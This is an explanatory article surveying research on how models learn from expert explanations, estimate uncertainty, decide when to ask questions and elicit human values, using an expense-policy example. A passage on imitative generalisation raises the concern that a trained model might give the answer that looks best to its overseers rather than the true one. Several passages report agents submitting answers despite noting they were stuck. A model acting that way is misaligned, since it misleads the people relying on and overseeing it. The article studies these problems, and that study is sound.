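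Hase and Bansal also tried a shorter explanation that gave only the two numbers to compare. A person would find it clearer, but accuracy stayed at about 75%, apparently because nothing marked the two numbers as different from the rest of the sequence. Even the full explanation failed when the two comparisons always agreed in the training data. Either comparison would then predict the label, and the model did not learn to rely on the one that determined it. This is worrying because reasons should be most valuable when labels can't show which comparison matters.

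On real data, retrieved explanations made no statistically significant difference. Hase and Bansal tested e-SNLI, where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and SemEval and TACRED, where the task is to identify how things named in a sentence are related. Accuracy changed by between −0.35 and +0.63 percentage points, while doubling TACRED's training data from 5,000 to 10,000 cases added 1.28 points. SemEval and TACRED were weak tests because they had only 203 and 169 explanations. But e-SNLI had more than half a million, so a shortage of explanations can't account for its result.

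One e-SNLI explanation reads "Not all babies are blonde." A language model very probably knows this already, and the sentence would help with few other cases. Hase and Bansal list several conditions for retrieval to work, including that explanations apply to more than one case, that the model can interpret them, and that something easy to compute links a new case to the right explanation. They suspect that at least one condition fails on these datasets but did not establish which.

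They also expected that people would have less to tell models as models came to know more, but that models would be able to do more with what people say as they got better at interpreting text. Both trends have continued since RoBERTa. A current model doesn't need 5,000 examples to learn how to read a two-number explanation, and it has even less use for facts about babies. But it can't know that one company's finance department cares about the employee's choice unless someone has written this down or past decisions reveal it. Explaining local rules like this one is most likely to be worth an expert's time, especially when there are few past decisions to learn from.

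### Searching for a framework people find plausible

Under *imitative generalisation*, a computer searches for an explanatory framework and people judge it, instead of supplying the reason themselves. Paul Christiano proposed the idea as "learning the prior", and Beth Barnes explained it in 2021 with the example of recognising dog breeds. If every husky in a set of labelled photographs is standing on snow, a neural network might learn that white pixels at the bottom of a picture mean "husky", and then fail on a husky on grass. A person would find it much more plausible that "husky" means a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf.

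Imitative generalisation looks for a text *z*, such as a guide to dog breeds, that makes the following sum as large as possible:

log P_H(z) + Σ log P_H(y | x, z)

P_H stands for human judgement. The first term measures how plausible people find the guide before they see the data. The second adds up, over all labelled photographs, how probable the correct label *y* for photograph *x* would seem to a person who assumed the guide was true. *Notes on Learning the Prior* explains that the *z* with the largest total of the two terms is the one people would consider most probable if they could study all the data and update their beliefs correctly.

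People can't score every guide against every photograph, so models learn to imitate their scores. Once the search has found the best guide, people use it to label a random sample of the new photographs, and another model learns from those labels how to label the rest. Because the sample is random, this model only has to extend people's judgements to more photographs of the same kind. Going from huskies on snow to huskies on grass is harder, and depends on what people find plausible.

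For example, suppose people consider the wolf-like description 1,000 times as plausible as the snow rule. With natural logarithms, this gives the description a lead of 6.9. If people using the snow rule would give the correct labels an average probability of 0.98, compared with 0.95 for people using the description, each photograph would reduce the lead by about 0.03. The snow rule would overtake the description after about 220 photographs. In a large dataset, what people find plausible therefore matters only if the rival frameworks fit almost equally well or if people find the bad one extremely improbable.

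Christiano wanted to oversee models that know more than people do. People can train a model only on questions whose answers they can check. On other questions, the model might give the true answer or the answer that would look best to people. Both ways of answering fit the training data, and Christiano argued that training may favour the second because it is simpler. If *z* contained what the model had learned in a form people could use, they could use that knowledge to judge the harder questions.

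The main objection is that *z* may have to be enormous. To compete with a network that learns directly from the data, it would have to contain everything useful that the network learns, which is more than a few pages of text could hold. Christiano first suggested something like a library, which another model would break down into readable pieces. He later concluded instead that *z* would have to resemble the structure of the network. In that case people would first have to understand the inside of a neural network, which is the problem interpretability research is trying to solve.

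The size of *z* also affects the two terms differently. A person may need only the page about huskies to label one photograph, but someone judging how plausible *z* is has to assess all of it, including how thousands of claims fit together. People are poor at assigning probabilities even to simple statements. *Notes on Learning the Prior* reports that Barnes herself said no version yet seemed likely to work, though she thought the direction was right.

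These objections are weaker for an expense policy, which fits on a few pages. A language model could draft several candidate policies from past decisions, and the finance expert could read each one in full and reject any that made a client's importance a reason to pay a claim. She would judge reasons instead of having to put her own into words. However, she might like a candidate because it sounds like official policy, even if it isn't how she decides.

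## Deciding when to ask

An expert's explanation of a local rule may be well worth her time, but the model has to choose which claims to ask her about. To do that, it needs to estimate how likely its answer is to be wrong and how much harm her reply would prevent.

### Calibration

Suppose the expense model reports 90% confidence in each of 100 decisions. If 90 of them are right, the model is *calibrated* at that level, because its confidence matches how often it is right. If only 70 are right, it is overconfident by 20 percentage points and will ask about too few claims.

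To choose which claims to ask about, a model needs uncertainty scores that are higher for wrong answers than for right ones. Calibration doesn't guarantee this. A model that gets 80% of claims right and reports 80% confidence in every one is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is no help in choosing between them. The usual measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. Random scores give 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

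### Four signals of doubt

**The probability of the answer.** A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to every possible next token. If the answer is simply "pay" or "refuse", the probability of that word can serve as a measure of the model's confidence. For longer answers, researchers average the logarithms of the token probabilities. This takes almost no extra computation, because the model computes the probabilities anyway, but companies that sell access to models often don't reveal the probabilities. *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026) notes that a model can be confident about each token and still uncertain about the meaning of its answer.

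**Disagreement among repeated samples.** *Semantic entropy* measures uncertainty about meaning. The system has the model answer the same question several times with some randomness, groups answers that mean the same thing, and calculates

H = −Σ p log₂ p

where *p* is the share of answers in each group. If the model refuses the Sunday dinner in all ten samples, the entropy is 0. If it refuses in seven and pays in three, the entropy is 0.88 bits, and an even split gives 1 bit.

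Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing*, tested a version of this as a signal for passing questions from a small model to a larger one. On school mathematics problems, it identified the small model's mistakes with an AUROC of 0.871. Passing on the questions with the highest entropy gave up to nine percentage points more accuracy than passing on the same number at random. On an invented arithmetic test, however, a rule based only on how hard the question looked did just as well, and token probability did worse than chance. The small models in these tests are also a poor guide to the best current ones. Pishehvar and colleagues calculate that, with ten samples per question, the method saves money only if the larger model costs more than 11 times as much per answer as the small one, even if it receives just one question in ten. The cost of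 sampling matters less when the alternative is asking an expert, since ten short model answers are usually much cheaper than a few minutes of her time.

**Stated confidence.** A system can have the model state its confidence from 0 to 100 with each answer. This takes a few extra tokens and works with any model. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 models on 200 four-option questions by Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the answer is right, 0 if it is wrong). In the example of 100 decisions at 90% confidence, the score would be 0.09 with 90 right and 0.25 with 70 right. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the lowest (best) score, 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer. Five models did worse than 0.1875, the expected score for guessing at random and stating 25% every time.

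Newer models still differ widely in how well their stated confidence matches their accuracy. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) asked six of them 41 questions about invented financial documents, three times each. With only the relevant documents available, GPT-5.6 Sol stated a confidence of at least 90 for all 123 answers, but only 83% were right. A rule to ask a person whenever confidence fell below 90 would never have made it ask. When Claude Fable 5 stated a confidence of at least 90, its average confidence was 94.5 and 95% of its answers were right. The study is small, and it may overstate overconfidence because its automatic grader rejected some correct answers for their wording.

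Overconfident scores can still be useful for ranking. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra choose open mathematical conjectures that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling, and estimate its chance for each. The estimates predicted its successes with an AUROC of 0.714, which is well above chance, but a ranking of this quality would still put many wrong answers above right ones.

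**Prompted self-questioning.** The model can also examine its draft answer by writing out which rule it applied, what the claim leaves out and whether an exception might exist. He and colleagues built a system that relies on a structured dialogue of this kind. The dialogue takes more text per case than a stated number, but it can identify specific missing information for the model to ask about. It is less clear how well such a dialogue predicts errors.

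The prompt could make the model more cautious about everything. In *What Makes Agent Memory Useful for Reliable Unanswerable Question Handling?*, Tan, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested a simpler intervention, a fixed written hint about questions that have no answer. With the hint, DeepSeek-V3.2 declined or queried 61% of the unanswerable questions in one dataset, up from 20%, but its accuracy on answerable questions fell from 51% to 45%. On another dataset, the share declined or queried rose from 65% to 87%, and accuracy on answerable questions fell from 64% to 51%.

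### What a query is worth

*Value of Information* (2026) describes the standard rule from decision theory for when to ask. For each possible question, the model estimates how much the answer would improve its decision on average, then subtracts a penalty for asking. It asks the question with the highest result, provided that result is above zero. A high chance of error therefore doesn't by itself justify a question. An assistant built on this principle in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) completed more tasks with fewer questions than the prompting and fine-tuning methods it was compared with.

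The rule gives no value to an answer that would not change the decision. *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a planner choosing a blend of ingredients for candy. Learning that glucose syrup has become more expensive lowers the expected profit but leaves the best blend the same, so the planner didn't need to ask. The maltose price is worth asking about because it changes the best blend.

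If the expert gives a reason as well as a label, her reply may also improve later decisions. Suppose, for illustration, that the model has a 0.2 chance of being wrong about the Sunday dinner, and that the penalty is 10 for a mistake and 5 for a query. A label can reduce the expected penalty for mistakes by at most 0.2 × 10 = 2, so the model should not ask for a label alone. But if the reply includes a reason that also settles ten later claims of the same kind, asking can reduce that penalty by up to 0.2 × 10 × 11 = 22.

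| Claim | Chance of error | Later claims the reply settles | Most that asking can save | After the query's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunday dinner, reply gives only a label | 0.2 | 0 | 2 | −3 |
| Sunday dinner, reply gives a reusable reason | 0.2 | 10 | 22 | 17 |
| Receipt with an unreadable total | 0.45 | 0 | 4.5 | −0.5 |

The figure of 22 assumes that the expert is right, that each later claim would have had the same chance and cost of error, that the model finds the reason and applies it correctly every time, and that nobody would have corrected the mistake in the meantime. Even if the reason worked for only two of the ten later claims, asking would save 6, more than it costs.

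The most uncertain claim is therefore not always the best one to ask about. The model is more than twice as likely to be wrong about the unreadable receipt, but a reply about it would not help with any other claim. If the model is sampled repeatedly, its answers might vary on both claims, which would not show which one raises a question about the policy. To tell, the model needs an estimate of how often similar claims come in, which could come from the company's past records.

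Reuse also makes calibration more important. With no later claims, the model should ask if its chance of error is above 50%. With ten, the threshold falls to about 4.5%, so even claims it is fairly sure about can be worth a query. Suppose that, with ten later claims, the model puts its chance of error at 2% when the true figure is 18%, roughly GPT-5.6 Sol's position in Sánchez's test. It would value the query at 2.2 and not ask, although the true value is 19.8. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026), which analyses when a model should defer to a stronger one, likewise finds that success depends on the model's calibration.

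The value of a reply also depends on what the model already knows. In one of Tang and colleagues' tasks, an agent plans rides for two vehicles without knowing that one of them has to return by 10:00. If the agent knows only the written records, even the safest plan could be 35% longer than necessary. If it knows all the other missing facts, that drops to under 1%. By contrast, learning that each ride is limited to 25 minutes makes no difference on its own but matters once the agent knows the rest. An agent that scores each question separately would misjudge the value of both answers.

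### Errors the model does not doubt

All of these calculations use the model's own estimate of its chance of error, which is too low when the model is confidently wrong. If the model misreads the weekend rule as a rule about the calendar, it may refuse the Sunday dinner in all ten samples. Semantic entropy is then zero, and both the probability of "refuse" and the model's stated confidence are probably high.

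*Revisiting Hallucination Detection with Effective Rank-based Uncertainty* (2025) distinguishes false answers caused by false knowledge from those caused by missing knowledge, weak reasoning, randomness or a failure to stick to the source. Uncertainty measures can often detect the other kinds, but a model that has learned something false usually states it with little uncertainty. A model can also give a false answer with high certainty when it has the right knowledge. In the tests in *HACK* (2025), this happened in between 9% and 43% of false answers on matters the model knew, depending on the model, the prompt and the measure.

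Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that training and common tests contribute to the problem by rewarding guessing over admitting uncertainty. But teaching models to admit uncertainty more often won't remove confident errors. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) points out that as models decline more of the questions they are unsure about, the remaining errors are mostly confident ones, which uncertainty signals are least able to detect. The same would happen to the expense model. As it got better at sending doubtful claims to the expert, more of its remaining mistakes would be in claims it was confident about and didn't send to her.

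In Sánchez's test, models that had to search a full set of documents were often confident in their wrong answers. Of the 167 wrong answers with a stated confidence, 120 (72%) had a confidence of 80 or more. A provisional regrading lowered this share to about 50%, so the exact share is uncertain, but both figures are high.

The problem is especially hard when nobody has written down the missing knowledge. *PRAXIS* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied coding agents, which are language models that search, write and test code, on projects with many unwritten conventions. An agent using DeepSeek-V3.2 completed only 19% of the tasks. Giving it the source code of everything the new function depended on raised this rate by about a fifth, and having it explore the project and summarise what it learned added only about 5% more.

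In the case Jiang and colleagues describe in detail, the agent had to write a function that sets up a document-search system. The project had two conventions for this. Programmers had to put each passage of text into a standard template before indexing it, because search queries went through the same template. They also had to register the language model with a shared component, or other parts of the program would silently use a different model. The agent followed neither convention, and its code ran without an error message but failed every test. The agent never looked for the missing information, and its written reasoning gave no sign that it had noticed a gap.

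Jiang and colleagues conclude that an agent without such knowledge does not realise anything is missing, so it will not look for it. They base this general claim on the one worked case and their own reading of other failures. The agent also had no expert to consult, so the experiment shows that it failed to notice the gap, not that it decided against asking. Still, *A Unified Issue Resolution Benchmark for Requirement Clarification, Planning, and Code Generation* (2026) found a similar pattern in three coding agents, which identified what the user wanted much more reliably than they identified a project's interfaces, structure and data rules.

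### Safeguards that do not rely on doubt

PRAXIS, Jiang and colleagues' system, avoids the problem by supplying knowledge whether or not the agent looks for it. The agent first practises by rewriting existing functions and comparing their behaviour with the originals. The system turns the differences into notes, attaches them to the relevant code and shows them whenever the agent opens that code. This raised DeepSeek-V3.2's success rate from 19% to 32% and GPT-5.5's from 16% to 43%, although Qwen3.6-Plus gained less than two percentage points. Replacing the automatic notes with a similarity search reduced DeepSeek-V3.2's rate to 28%. The expense system could do something similar by showing the expert's reason with every weekend claim. But PRAXIS could learn from practice because it had correct code to compare with. An expense system has no such reference until someone has checked its decisions,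 and it can only show reasons it has already collected.

Random audits can find reasons of this kind. The system sends the expert a random sample of decisions that the model was sure about. If 2% of them are wrong, a sample of 50 has a 64% chance of including at least one mistake. An audit also measures how often confident decisions are wrong, which the model's own signals can't establish. However, with the illustrative numbers used earlier, checking a decision that has a 2% chance of being wrong is worthwhile only if the reply settles at least 24 later claims. Audits are therefore best at finding common misreadings. If a misreading affects one decision in a thousand, a sample of 50 has only about a 5% chance of including it.

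Queries triggered by novelty are more selective. The system asks when a claim is unlike those it has seen, however confident the model is. This would help with the first claim from a new overseas office, but the system wouldn't ask about a Sunday dinner, because the claim looks ordinary. The novelty warnings in ripple-down rules similarly missed unusual combinations of ordinary results. Similarity between texts can also mislead. When Pishehvar and colleagues predicted success from the outcomes of similar past questions, the AUROC was 0.908 on one dataset and 0.518, about chance, on another.

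A second model could also check the first, which would save the expert's time. This works best if the two make different mistakes, but in Sánchez's test the six models tended to fail on the same questions. Of the questions that at least one model got wrong, 47% were missed by most of the models under the original grading and 14% under the provisional regrading. Models from different companies may also misunderstand a company's policy in the same way because none of them has seen the unwritten part.

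A sensible arrangement would send the expert mostly cases where the model's confidence is low and reserve a small, fixed share of the expert's time for random audits, with more checks on new kinds of claims. The right split depends on how often the model's confident decisions are wrong, so it has to start as a guess and change with the audit results.

### Asking too little and too much

Agents often fail to ask even when they can. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 combinations of models and *harnesses*, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its input. With full instructions, the agents obeyed the restrictions on a task in 99% of runs. When the instructions left the restrictions out, they finished 78% of tasks but obeyed the restrictions in only 5% of runs. Huang and colleagues estimate that complete answers to the questions the agents did ask would have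 raised this to 9%. The test is harsh, because an agent may reasonably assume that it can do what nobody has forbidden. The harness also made a large difference to how often agents asked. Across the tasks with unclear or missing information, they asked in 27% of runs with one harness and in 9–11% with the other three.

In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) measured both asking too little and asking too much. They took 300 programming and database tasks and removed, obscured or contradicted several necessary facts in each. A simulated teacher supplied a fact only if a question targeted it. On the database tasks, GPT-5.3-Codex's questions targeted only 14% of the gaps, while Claude Opus 4.6's targeted 61%. On the programming tasks, Opus 4.6 missed about two-thirds of the gaps, and about three-quarters of its questions were irrelevant.

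Opus 4.6 did not always ask when it noticed a gap. In 45% of one class of its failures, it wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted an answer anyway. Many gaps become visible only during the work, so a system that allows questions only at the start will miss them. When Opus 4.6 could read a database task but not inspect the database, the share of gaps it asked about fell from 61% to 11%.

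Newer models do much better. On Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* leaderboard, as of December 2026, Muse Wonder 1.0 scores 79.7 and Claude Fable 5.2 scores 77.3, compared with 38.3 for Opus 4.6. The leaderboard's measure is unstated, so these scores can be compared with each other but not with the earlier results. When told to ask, the best models also learn most of what they need. In Li, Wang and colleagues' *SWE-Clar* (2026), GPT-6 Astra questioned a simulated client before building software, then scored 87.5% on questions about the client's requirements and delivered working software in 67 of 100 tasks. This is good evidence that it can ask useful questions, but not that it would recognise the need for them without being told.

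Models still have difficulty telling which missing facts matter. Tang and colleagues gave four models planning tasks with missing facts, some of which changed the best plan. Others looked just as important but made no difference, such as the return time of a vehicle that would be back early anyway. The models uncovered 39–52% of the facts that mattered and 32–41% of those that only looked important. Their first plans were unworkable in 58–98% of tasks, compared with 5–28% when they had all the facts from the start.

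Tang and colleagues also had 19 people answer an agent's questions in 79 sessions. After the agent proposed a wrong plan, 43% of people's replies left out the fact that would have corrected it, compared with 7% of replies from an ordinary simulated teacher. Tests with simulated teachers may therefore overstate how much an agent learns from one question, and a model that asks at the right moment may still have to ask again.

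## Choosing the question and training models to ask it

After the model decides to ask about the Sunday dinner, it has to choose a question. Some questions take the finance expert much more effort to answer than others, and their answers are useful for different things.

| Query | A possible reply | What the model gets | What the expert has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why should the company pay? | "The client chose the date." | One reason, as general or specific as she happens to make it | Guess what the model doesn't already know |
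| Why pay for this dinner but not for the Saturday cinema ticket? | "The client set the date. Nobody made him go to the cinema." | A difference that separates two cases | Compare two claims |
| Which detail mattered? | "The client's email suggesting Sunday." | The relevant evidence, but not how it bears on the answer | Point to something in the claim |
| What would change your answer? | "If the client had offered Friday as well." | A limit on the reason | Imagine claims that nobody has made |
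| What is the rule? | "We pay for weekend spending if the employee had no choice about the date." | A statement that could settle many claims | Put into words something she may never have stated, including the exceptions |

A plain "why?" is the easiest question to ask, but the expert's answer may give the model no new information. Asking which detail mattered takes the least of her time but has the same weakness as highlights. Asking her to contrast two cases shows her where the model is uncertain, much as TEIRESIAS showed its expert where the reasoning had gone wrong. The model has to choose the second case well, though. If it compared the dinner with a Sunday meal that an employee ate alone, she might answer that a client was at the dinner, which is an accidental difference.

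Asking the expert what would change her answer is the most direct way to find exceptions, but she has to think of them. The model can instead make up a claim and ask about it: "Would you still pay for a Saturday hotel if the work ended on Friday and the employee stayed on?" She only has to say no to rule out the lesson that the company pays for all weekend spending on client trips. But the model can only invent this claim if it has already generated both that lesson and the one about choice. Made-up claims therefore help it decide between rules it has already generated, but are unlikely to reveal a new one.

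### Asking how two categories differ

Liang, Zou and Yu (2020), in *ALICE*, built an image classifier that chose which pairs of species to ask an expert to tell apart. They began with 375 photographs of 25 bird species, 15 of each. The system measured how much the species overlapped in its internal representation of the photographs and picked the three pairs that overlapped most. For each pair, it asked the expert "How would you differentiate" one from the other, without showing any pictures. The expert replied, for example, that the ring-billed gull has a black ring near the tip of its bill, while the California gull has a red spot there.

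A simple parser extracted only the word "bill" from this reply and ignored the ring and the spot. The system then cut out the bill from every training photograph of the two gull species and used the cut-outs, along with the full photographs, to train a small extra classifier for that pair. The reply identified which body part to compare, but the classifier still had to learn from the photographs how the two species' bills differed.

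After four rounds and 12 explanations, accuracy had risen from 59.5% to 76.1%. Doubling the number of photographs instead gave 75.9%, so each explanation helped about as much as 30 labelled photographs. Only part of the gain came from the expert's explanations. The extra classifiers alone raised accuracy to between 66% and 67%, so about 7 percentage points came from the system working out, without help, which species to separate. Adding only the cut-outs brought no improvement. When the system picked pairs at random, accuracy fell to 42.7%, well below the starting point. The choice of pairs therefore mattered a lot, but random pairs also gave the classifier a bad structure, so the drop can't be attributed to worse questions alone.

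The figure of 30 photographs per explanation also leaves out some of the work involved. The expert, an amateur bird watcher, consulted a field guide before writing each explanation, and Liang and colleagues used studies of other tasks to estimate how long explanations take. The cut-outs relied on a dataset in which people had already marked the position of every bird's bill. In a second test, on how the people in a photograph are related, an explanation was worth about 13 labels, but Liang and colleagues converted those explanations from an existing collection of facts instead of asking anyone a question.

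### Letting the model run the interview

A language model can use replies that contain much more than the name of a body part, and it can write its own questions. Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, had GPT-4 interview people on three topics: which online articles they would read, when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread, and which email addresses a website should accept. GPT-4 made up cases for the person to judge in some interviews and asked yes/no or open questions in others. For comparison, some participants wrote a description of their preferences instead, and some labelled existing articles. Each of the 388 participants had five minutes. GPT-4 then used the replies to predict the same person's judgements of new cases.

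GPT-4's questions led to better predictions than the written descriptions in 6 of 10 comparisons, and in 7 of 10 when the measure also rewarded speed. Yes/no questions beat written descriptions on all three topics, although the difference for stealing bread could have been due to chance. For articles, open questions worked clearly better than labelling. Participants generally found it less tiring to judge cases or answer yes/no questions than to write a description. They could also answer a yes/no question with a reason that GPT-4 had not requested. One participant said that stealing bread for a starving child was ethical "bc its to help a child in need".

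The written descriptions were the closest thing in this experiment to asking "what is the rule?" For email addresses, they made GPT-4's predictions slightly worse than having no information. That may have been noise, but some participants did state rules they didn't follow. One wrote that an address should end in ".com or co.uk" and then accepted one that ended in ".edu". Asking about a made-up ".edu" address would have quickly revealed the mismatch. So when an expert gives an expense model a general rule, the model should test it by asking about a few invented expense claims.

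Li and colleagues relied on prompts alone, which leave it to the model to decide when to follow up and when to move on. Anugraha, Padmakumar and Yang (2026), in *SparkMe*, made this trade-off explicit by scoring an interview as

U = αC − βL + γE

where *C* is how thoroughly the interview covers a list of planned topics, *E* is how well it covers relevant topics that the interviewee brings up, and *L* is the burden on the interviewee, such as the number of questions. The weights α, β and γ depend on the purpose of the interview. Every few turns, the system simulates several ways the conversation could continue and favours the direction with the highest expected score. In the expense case, alcohol and approvals might be on the list, while the special rules for staff abroad might come up only because the expert mentioned them.

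With simulated interviewees, SparkMe covered 4.7% more of the planned topics than the best earlier system and needed fewer turns. In a study with 70 people from seven professions, participants and others in their occupations rated its interviews as better and more adaptive than a baseline system's. These results measure how much an interview brings out. Li and colleagues gave their interviews a harder test, in which GPT-4 had to predict what the person would decide next.

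Careful choice of questions may help less when people haven't made up their minds. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024) points out that people can be indecisive about moral dilemmas and judge similar ones differently. A system that picks each question to be as informative as possible could therefore treat hesitation as a principle. Repeating a question in slightly different words would be a simple check, though the expert would have to answer again. Simulated interviewees are also a poor substitute for people on moral questions. Li and colleagues found that GPT-4 could imitate people well on questions about articles and email addresses, but not on questions about stealing bread.

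### The moral graph

People often answer a moral question with a slogan, which makes it hard to predict how they would judge the next case. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) had GPT-4 interview 500 Americans to find out what lay behind such answers. The goal was to build a shared set of values on which developers could train a model. Participants were chosen to represent the US population by age, sex and political affiliation.

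Each participant picked one of three messages that someone might send to ChatGPT. In one, a Christian girl who is considering an abortion asks what to do. In another, a parent asks how to make a ten-year-old do his homework. In the third, someone asks what weapons the rioters of 6 January 2021 used. GPT-4 then asked the participant what ChatGPT should consider in its reply.

Klingefjord and colleagues follow the philosopher Charles Taylor in defining values as criteria that people use in choosing and that are not merely instrumental. Someone choosing a restaurant to reconnect with a close friend may want it to be open and to be quiet enough for an intimate conversation, but only the intimacy is a value in this sense. In the interview, people are asked what they pay attention to when choosing, so that their values become concrete. Two people who both say they value honesty may pay attention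 to different things, such as the limits of their evidence or whether their words feel true to themselves.

To get past slogans, the interviewer usually starts by asking what the participant pays attention to in similar choices. If the reply is a rule, it can ask what good the rule is meant to achieve. If the participant is stuck, it can ask about a time when they lived by the value, or about somebody they admire who does. It then drafts a *values card* with a title, a short summary and a list of things to pay attention to, and the participant can ask for changes to the card. 97% of participants arrived at a card. The system merged cards that expressed the same value, which left 85.

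GPT-4 also helped to link the cards by writing short stories in which someone moves from one value to another. Each participant read three stories and said whether the person in each had become wiser. In one story, the narrator has always relied on discipline but notices, during a chat about astronomy, that curiosity is a stronger motive. If most readers agreed that the person had become wiser, the study added a link from the first value to the second. Each link applies only in a stated context, which for this story is when motivation is a problem. The result is a *moral graph* with 100 links.

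Klingefjord and colleagues used PageRank, an algorithm that ranks web pages by the links between them, to find the best value for a context. If some participants prefer *A* to *B* and others prefer *D* to *A*, both judgements count in favour of *D*, whereas a simple vote count would ignore the first. A system that uses the graph matches the current situation to a context, retrieves the highest-ranked card and has the model attend to what it lists. A card for weekend expenses might list who fixed the date and what alternatives the employee had. The graph would then work as an explanation memory that also records which reasons should give way to others.

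Participants liked the process, which typically took 15 minutes, and 89.1% felt well represented afterwards. The study showed participants their own value next to one that others had judged wiser and one judged less wise, and 89% thought their value's position was fair. On every relevant survey question, the process scored higher than two exercises in which 300 people each voted on one another's short statements. That kind of voting, which Anthropic had used in an earlier project, tends to favour vague principles such as "The AI should be fun."

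There is also some evidence that the graph can pick out relevant experience. In 60 interviews, participants said they had had or considered an abortion, and they most often expressed the value "Informed Autonomy". As the study added more participants' judgements, this value rose to the top of the ranking but slipped slightly in a simple count of votes. The evidence covers only one value on one topic, and only 22% of those interviews produced the value.

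Klingefjord and colleagues tested whether cards generalise by asking participants which cards would be wise to apply to their chosen message. Participants picked cards from the other two messages about as often as cards from their own (38.3% and 38.2% of the time). However, the system had selected the cards partly because they resembled the participant's own value, which makes the high rate of approval for the other messages' cards less surprising. The test also measures only whether people endorse a card for a new situation, not whether a model would apply it there as they would.

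The stories are probably the weakest part of the method. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4's biases could influence the graph and that they don't know how much a convincing story can sway people. A good writer could just as easily describe someone who drifts from hobby to hobby and finally discovers discipline. The links were almost entirely consistent, with only one small cycle, but GPT-4 had also chosen which changes to write about. Showing some participants the same pair of values in the opposite order would show how much the story matters. Klingefjord and colleagues also note that all participants were American, that the method doesn't address conflicts that are really about power, and that they had not yet trained a model on the graph.

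One published interview shows how a card can omit part of what a person said. The participant first said that the girl "would be committing murder". After several questions, they recalled that they had once thought they were pregnant and would have had an abortion, and said that their faith had since matured. GPT-4 produced a card called "Religious Adherence", which tells ChatGPT to help users adhere to their religious beliefs. The participant objected that this should apply only to Christians, because encouraging another religion would violate their own. GPT-4 replied that the card would not guide conversations with all users, even though the study aimed to build a shared target for training. The participant repeated the restriction twice, but GPT-4 ended the interview without adding it to the card.

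*Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) describes this method as filtering out ideological slogans to reveal the criteria underneath. In this interview, the filter also removed the participant's judgement that abortion is killing, so a model that followed the card could give quite different advice to a girl whose church permits abortion. Participants' satisfaction with their cards can't reveal this loss. To detect it, the study would have needed a test like that of Li and colleagues, in which a model uses someone's card to predict their judgements of new cases.

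Interviewing some people twice would also help. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) questions the common assumption that people's answers to moral questions are stable. If a second interview produced a different card, the first card may have captured what the participant happened to think of that day.

### Rewarding a model for learning from a teacher

In all these interviews, the questions depended on prompts. Researchers at Google DeepMind have since trained models to get more out of a conversation (Cook, Antognini and colleagues, 2026, *Learning to Learn from Language Feedback with Social Meta-Learning*). They named their method, social meta-learning, after the process by which children learn how to learn from other people. A student model tries to solve a problem by talking with a teacher model that has private information, such as the correct answer or the results of running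 the student's program. The teacher need not be more capable than the student. In the main experiments, both were copies of Gemma 3 12B, a small model, and training changed only the student's weights.

The student gets a reward of 1 if it reaches a correct solution within four turns and 0 if it doesn't, with a discount that makes early success worth more. For each problem, the training procedure generates eight dialogues and compares their rewards:

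A = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation

Training then makes the student more likely to repeat what it wrote in dialogues with a positive *A* and less likely to repeat what it wrote in the others. Ignoring the discount, if two of the eight dialogues succeed, each success gets a score of about 1.7 and each failure about −0.6. If all eight fail, they have the same reward, so the student learns nothing from that problem. The teacher's hints are useful partly because they make it possible for the student to solve problems it could never solve alone.

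This reward includes nothing specifically for asking questions. A student can succeed by making good use of the teacher's unprompted corrections, and without further help it was slow to start asking questions. Cook and colleagues therefore added an earlier stage called *Q-priming*. They generated practice dialogues and sometimes replaced the student's wrong answers with questions. The chance of replacement fell by a quarter with each turn, so most questions came early. To help the model write a useful question, they showed it both its failed attempt and the teacher's private information. They fine-tuned the student on these dialogues before the reward-based training, in which it had to ask questions without seeing the answer.

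Cook and colleagues trained the student on 2,000 competition mathematics problems and tested it on 500 others. Training dialogues had at most four turns, but the student kept improving for up to ten turns in the test, and its lead over models trained to answer in a single turn grew as the conversation went on. Students trained on mathematics also made better use of feedback on programming problems, and vice versa. A stronger teacher made little difference during training but a clear difference afterwards, which suggests that a model can learn this skill from a weak teacher but still needs informative replies when it uses it.

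Another test is closer to the expense model's situation because it reveals mathematics problems piece by piece. The training had used only complete problems.

| Training on mathematics | Accuracy on complete problems | Accuracy when the problem arrives in pieces |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.0% | 62.7% |
| Rewards for single answers | 94.4% | 63.7% |
| Rewards for dialogues | 94.1% | 69.9% |

Training on dialogues raised accuracy by 7.2 points when the problem came in pieces, while training on single answers hardly helped. The student still scored 24 points lower than when it saw the whole problem at once. The simulated user in this test supplies the next piece at every turn, whether or not the student asks for it, so a student could do better simply by waiting and revising its answer when new information arrived. The improvement therefore doesn't show that the student had learned to ask good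 questions.

The evidence about questions comes from a separate run with Q-priming. On problems revealed in pieces, the student from that run was more than five times as likely as the original model to ask a clarifying question, and it tried to answer too early far less often. Q-priming also led to more correct solutions on the competition problems than the same two stages of training without the inserted questions, which is better evidence that the questions were useful than the increase in their number.

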